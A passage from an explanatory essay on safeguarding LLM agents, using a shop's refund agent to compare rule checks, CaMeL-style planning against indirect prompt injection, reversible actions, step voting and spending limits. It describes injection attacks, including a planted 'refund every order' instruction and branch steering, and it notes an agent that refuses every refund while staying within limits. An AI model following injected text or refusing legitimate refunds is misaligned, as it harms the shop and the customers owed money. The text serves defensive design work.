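The shop can also let the model choose freely and check each choice before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for writing rules for these checks. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to check, and a response. Under one rule, the program asks the user to confirm before the agent transfers money to anyone who isn't a verified family member. Other rules stop the agent or run a predefined action. A rule can also make the model re-examine its plan, but this relies on the model's judgement again, so it provides no guarantee.

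AgentSpec's rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe code runs in tests and added only milliseconds of delay. Writing the rules is harder than enforcing them. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for simulated household robots, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazardous actions.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested rules on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, where the tools accept any well-formed request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, 78% of failures left the database wrong without an error message. The team added four checks that read the database and rejected forbidden changes.

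| Measure, GPT-4o mini on 50 airline tasks | Without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| All five runs succeed | 8.0% | 26.0% |

The gain in average success was almost the same in a second test with three times as many runs. With GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the team ran that test only once and the gain could be close to zero. The checks were especially useful on a task where the user gives false information to get a forbidden cancellation. The agent handled this task correctly in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them. The difference arose because the check uses the booking data, not the user's account.

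The rules varied a lot in accuracy. The cancellation rule blocked 161 requests, all correctly, while the baggage rule blocked 42, only 2 of them correctly. The paper credits nearly all of the improvement to the cancellation rule, but leaving that rule out of a set of five lowered success by only 2 points, so its contribution is less certain than the paper suggests.

Correctly blocking an action doesn't ensure that the agent completes the task. On one task, the same rule blocked the agent repeatedly, and it failed all five times. Reddy and colleagues' program also lets an action through if a check crashes. This avoids blocking valid requests, but a shop that wants a guarantee that its rules are followed would need to reject the action instead.

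Newer systems differ mainly in what their rules can use. *NOMOS* (2026) turns a written policy into checks that rely only on tool results and the user's messages, never on the model's own claims. *Agentao* (2026) can allow an action, ask a person or deny it, and it denies some operations before checking any other rule. The rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can refer to earlier events, including those involving other agents. The shop needs rules like these to limit the total refunded in a day, because a single refund doesn't show the sum of the others.

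*ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Suppose a check rejects any refund above the order's price. If the order cost 6,000 yen, the check might ignore the currency, compare 6,000 with 6,000 and approve a refund of $6,000.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

Checking an action doesn't show what led the model to choose it. This matters when an agent reads text from strangers. In an indirect prompt injection, for example, a customer's message contains instructions such as "refund every order on this account", which the model may follow. Training and filters make this less likely, but *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that bypassed more than a dozen such defences.

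Debenedetti and colleagues published a different kind of defence, CaMeL, in 2025. Suppose a member of staff asks the refund agent to deal with the latest message about order 1182. CaMeL would work like this:

1. A planning model sees the request and the list of tools, but not the customer's message. It writes a short program that fetches the order and the message, asks whether the message reports a fault, and, if it does, refunds the recorded price.
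2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
3. To find out whether the message reports a fault, the interpreter sends it to a second model, which has no tools. The answer goes into a variable whose content the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter gives every value labels that record where it came from and who may read it. A value made from several others inherits the restrictions on all of them.
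5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the policy for that tool.

The message can't add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before any model read the message. The labels control where data goes. Suppose the customer, the staff and the courier may read the order record, while the staff and the accountant may read the supplier's invoice. A text that draws on both may go only to the staff, so the interpreter would block a letter to the customer that included the wholesale price from the invoice.

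The message can still affect which part of the program runs. If it misleads the second model into answering "yes", the shop pays $40 it doesn't owe. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) call this branch steering in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. A stricter policy allows an important action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Under that policy, the refund would need a person's approval even when the complaint was genuine.

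Labels also don't protect against the model's own mistakes, as Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge. In the yen case, every value came from the shop's own records, so labels would not have stopped the $6,000 from going out.

According to Kolluri and colleagues, defences of this type reduce the task completion rate by up to 30% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks with planted attacks. Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL does, across a range of models.

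Some of the loss is hard to avoid because the data determines what the agent has to do. Nobody can plan the steps for "do everything on the list in this email" without reading the email. FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, lets the planning model read untrusted data when necessary, but then restricts the model's later actions more tightly.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison is unfair. It gives the protected agent no human help, while the unprotected agent would in practice have to ask a person before every important action. They therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent could complete without asking anyone. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

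| Agent | Completed with no approvals |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every important action | 24.3% |
| The same agent with labels, asking only when a check fails | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, the team's own design | 59.1% |

Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can take them into account when planning. It can also ask a person to vouch for an email once, instead of asking them to approve ten separate actions that follow from it. The person then has to read that email carefully, because everything in it becomes trusted. All of these figures measure how much an agent can do alone, and their use as a measure of safe autonomy rests on the assumption that approvers notice attacks.

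Later designs are meant to recover more of the lost tasks. *APPA* (2026) can move risky reading into a separate branch of the work. It completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. The rule of three would put the rate of successful attacks below about 0.23%, but only for attacks like those tested, and real attackers look for new ones. *SPA* (2026) extends planning with labels to agents that keep data from one request to the next. A survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), describes a multi-agent version of CaMeL that keeps instructions and tool data in separate channels.

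The approach is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, because the planning model has no access to what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues had the planning model write branches in advance for the situations the agent might meet. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks, and the agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

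### Making actions reversible

If the shop can't prevent a wrong action, it may be able to undo it. The order system can mark an order as cancelled instead of deleting it. The refund tool can hold payments until the evening, so that no money leaves before then, whatever the model outputs during the day.

The protection then depends on someone noticing the mistake in time. If 1% of the shop's 50,000 yearly refunds are wrong and the evening review catches four out of five of them, 100 wrong payments still go out each year, down from 500. The review also makes customers wait longer for their money.

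The agent must not be able to release the held payments itself, or delete the backups along with the data. Staff should also test the reversal beforehand. Some actions can't be reversed, such as emailing one customer's address to another customer.

### Voting at each step

Voting is meant to stop a wrong output from becoming an action, while the restrictions above limit what a wrong output can do. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked a model several times for each step and accepted the first answer to lead every other answer by k votes.

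Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one competing wrong answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes that scatter over several answers are less likely to win. The chance that the right answer wins is

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The formula has a short proof:

1. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w.
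2. Swap every vote. The wrong answer now wins by the same margin, with probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k).
3. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is. The right answer is therefore (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely to win as the wrong one, and this gives the formula.

With p = 0.99, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 99. If k is 3, the right answer is 99³, or 970,299, times as likely to win as the wrong one. About one decision in 970,300 would then be wrong, so a million steps would contain about 1.03 errors on average. The chance of no errors is e^(−1.03), or about 36%. If k is 4, the expected number of errors falls to about 0.01.

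| Required lead, k | Wrong decisions | Chance of a million correct steps | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically 0 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising the required lead in votes, k, from 3 to 4 takes a third more computation and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, n. Without voting, the chance of success is p^n, where p is the chance of getting one step right, and it quickly approaches zero as n grows.

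**The million-step experiment.** Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves. Each call to GPT-4.1 mini handled one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the new position.

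The team set k to 3, and the system made every move correctly. Before counting votes, it discarded replies longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to voting. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary code can solve it. Every prompt included the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Under that strategy, each position has one correct next move, and a computer can check whether two votes match. The model's answers also had no outside effects until the vote was over.

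The steps must be small. If each vote covered 100 moves instead of one, only about 37% of votes would be entirely right at p = 0.99, and the wrong ones could differ in many ways, so the system would need far more votes to find a winner. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of moves in each vote.

The answers also have to be comparable. Two emails to a customer will almost never match word for word, so for the refund agent, the program should compare only the requested action, the order number and the amount. Software design is much harder to divide in this way because many different answers can be acceptable.

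The formula assumes that errors are independent, so each vote has the same chance p of being right, whatever the earlier votes were. If the model tends to make the same mistake on a particular step, p for that step may be below 0.5, and voting then makes the right answer less likely. At p = 0.3, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer only 7% of the time. One such step among a million would make 93% of attempts fail, even if every other step were perfect.

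Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of this problem. In a pilot test, they ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. In the full run, a few steps had unusually high error rates for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. A pilot test can easily miss steps this rare. When the program tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of discarding them, the first two votes were both wrong on far more steps than if the errors had been independent.

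Shared mistakes are common in less orderly tasks. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to stand in for individual voters. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of these voters, and using five runs represented the worst-served group no better than using one. Majority voting also helped little in Mehta's tests.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

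Adding voters can't solve this. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that if the correlation between voters is 0.1, the result of a thousand votes is about as uncertain as that of ten independent ones. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured correlations between open-weight models from different families. If each model is right 80% of the time, then with correlations in the measured range, voting would still make 21% to 90% as many errors as a single model, however many models voted.

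If the model gets the currency of the yen order right in only one run out of 50, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of a correct refund to about 1 in 118,000. The agreement between runs would also make the $6,000 payment look well supported. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, which might help if the wording caused the mistake. A check in ordinary code that compares the two currencies takes less computation and is more certain to catch this error.

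### Limits for the refund agent

Suppose the refund tool rejects any payment over $200. It will then block the $6,000 refund whatever the model outputs, provided that the limit applies to the dollars that will leave the account. But the agent could still make a hundred $200 payments and lose $20,000, or split a large refund into small ones, so the shop also needs a limit on the total.

The limit on total daily refunds should be based on what the shop normally refunds. At 50,000 refunds a year and about $40 each, the shop pays out nearly $5,500 a day, so the $2,000 limit in the first example would stop the agent before the day was half over. A limit of $8,000 leaves room for busy days. It also allows a loss of up to $8,000 a day, or $2.9 million if nobody noticed for a year, so staff should get an alert well before the agent reaches the limit.

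All copies of the agent must share one limit. If two copies both read a total of $7,900 and then each pay $100, the shop exceeds the limit. The payment system should reserve each amount before it pays, so that the second copy reads the new total.

| Restriction | What holds whatever the model outputs | What it costs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above $200 | No single payment exceeds $200 | Staff handle expensive orders | Many small wrong payments |
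| No more than $8,000 a day | The day's loss has a limit | Some customers wait on very busy days | The same loss again the next day |
| Payment only to the card used for the order | No money goes to a stranger's account | Staff handle cancelled cards | A refund on the wrong order |
| Standard letters only | The agent can't make up a promise | Replies are less helpful | The wrong letter |
| Payments held until the evening | Staff have time to stop a payment | Slower refunds | A mistake that nobody notices |

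These limits don't ensure that the agent refunds people who are owed money. An agent that refused every refund would satisfy every limit in the table, so the manager still has to measure how often the agent makes the right decision.

### Whether restrictions defeat the purpose

One objection is that people use agents for their ability to deal with situations nobody planned for, and every restriction removes some of that ability. The drop in completed tasks on AgentDojo is good evidence for this, as is the refund tree, which is little more than a conventional program that uses a model to answer one question.

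The objection is weaker where the blocked action was a mistake. Reddy and colleagues' checks raised the success rate because a forbidden booking change usually ruined the task. Restrictions can also replace human approvals. This helps because an agent that asks about everything is slow, and people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. According to Kolluri and colleagues' figures, labels let an agent do more without supervision.

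How much a restriction reduces an agent's usefulness therefore depends on the work. Refunds need only a few kinds of action, so the shop loses little by restricting its agent to those. An agent that investigates software faults may need commands that nobody can list in advance. Its owner can let it run any command in a disposable copy of the system, with no network connection and no live data, and restrict only the step that moves its work into the real system. Somebody still has to review the result before it goes live.

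Restrictions that leave an agent with no permitted way to finish its task can also cause trouble, much as OpenAI's impossible tasks did before the Hugging Face attack. A refund agent whose payment is blocked should therefore always have another option, such as passing the case to staff, and the shop should test how often the agent takes it.
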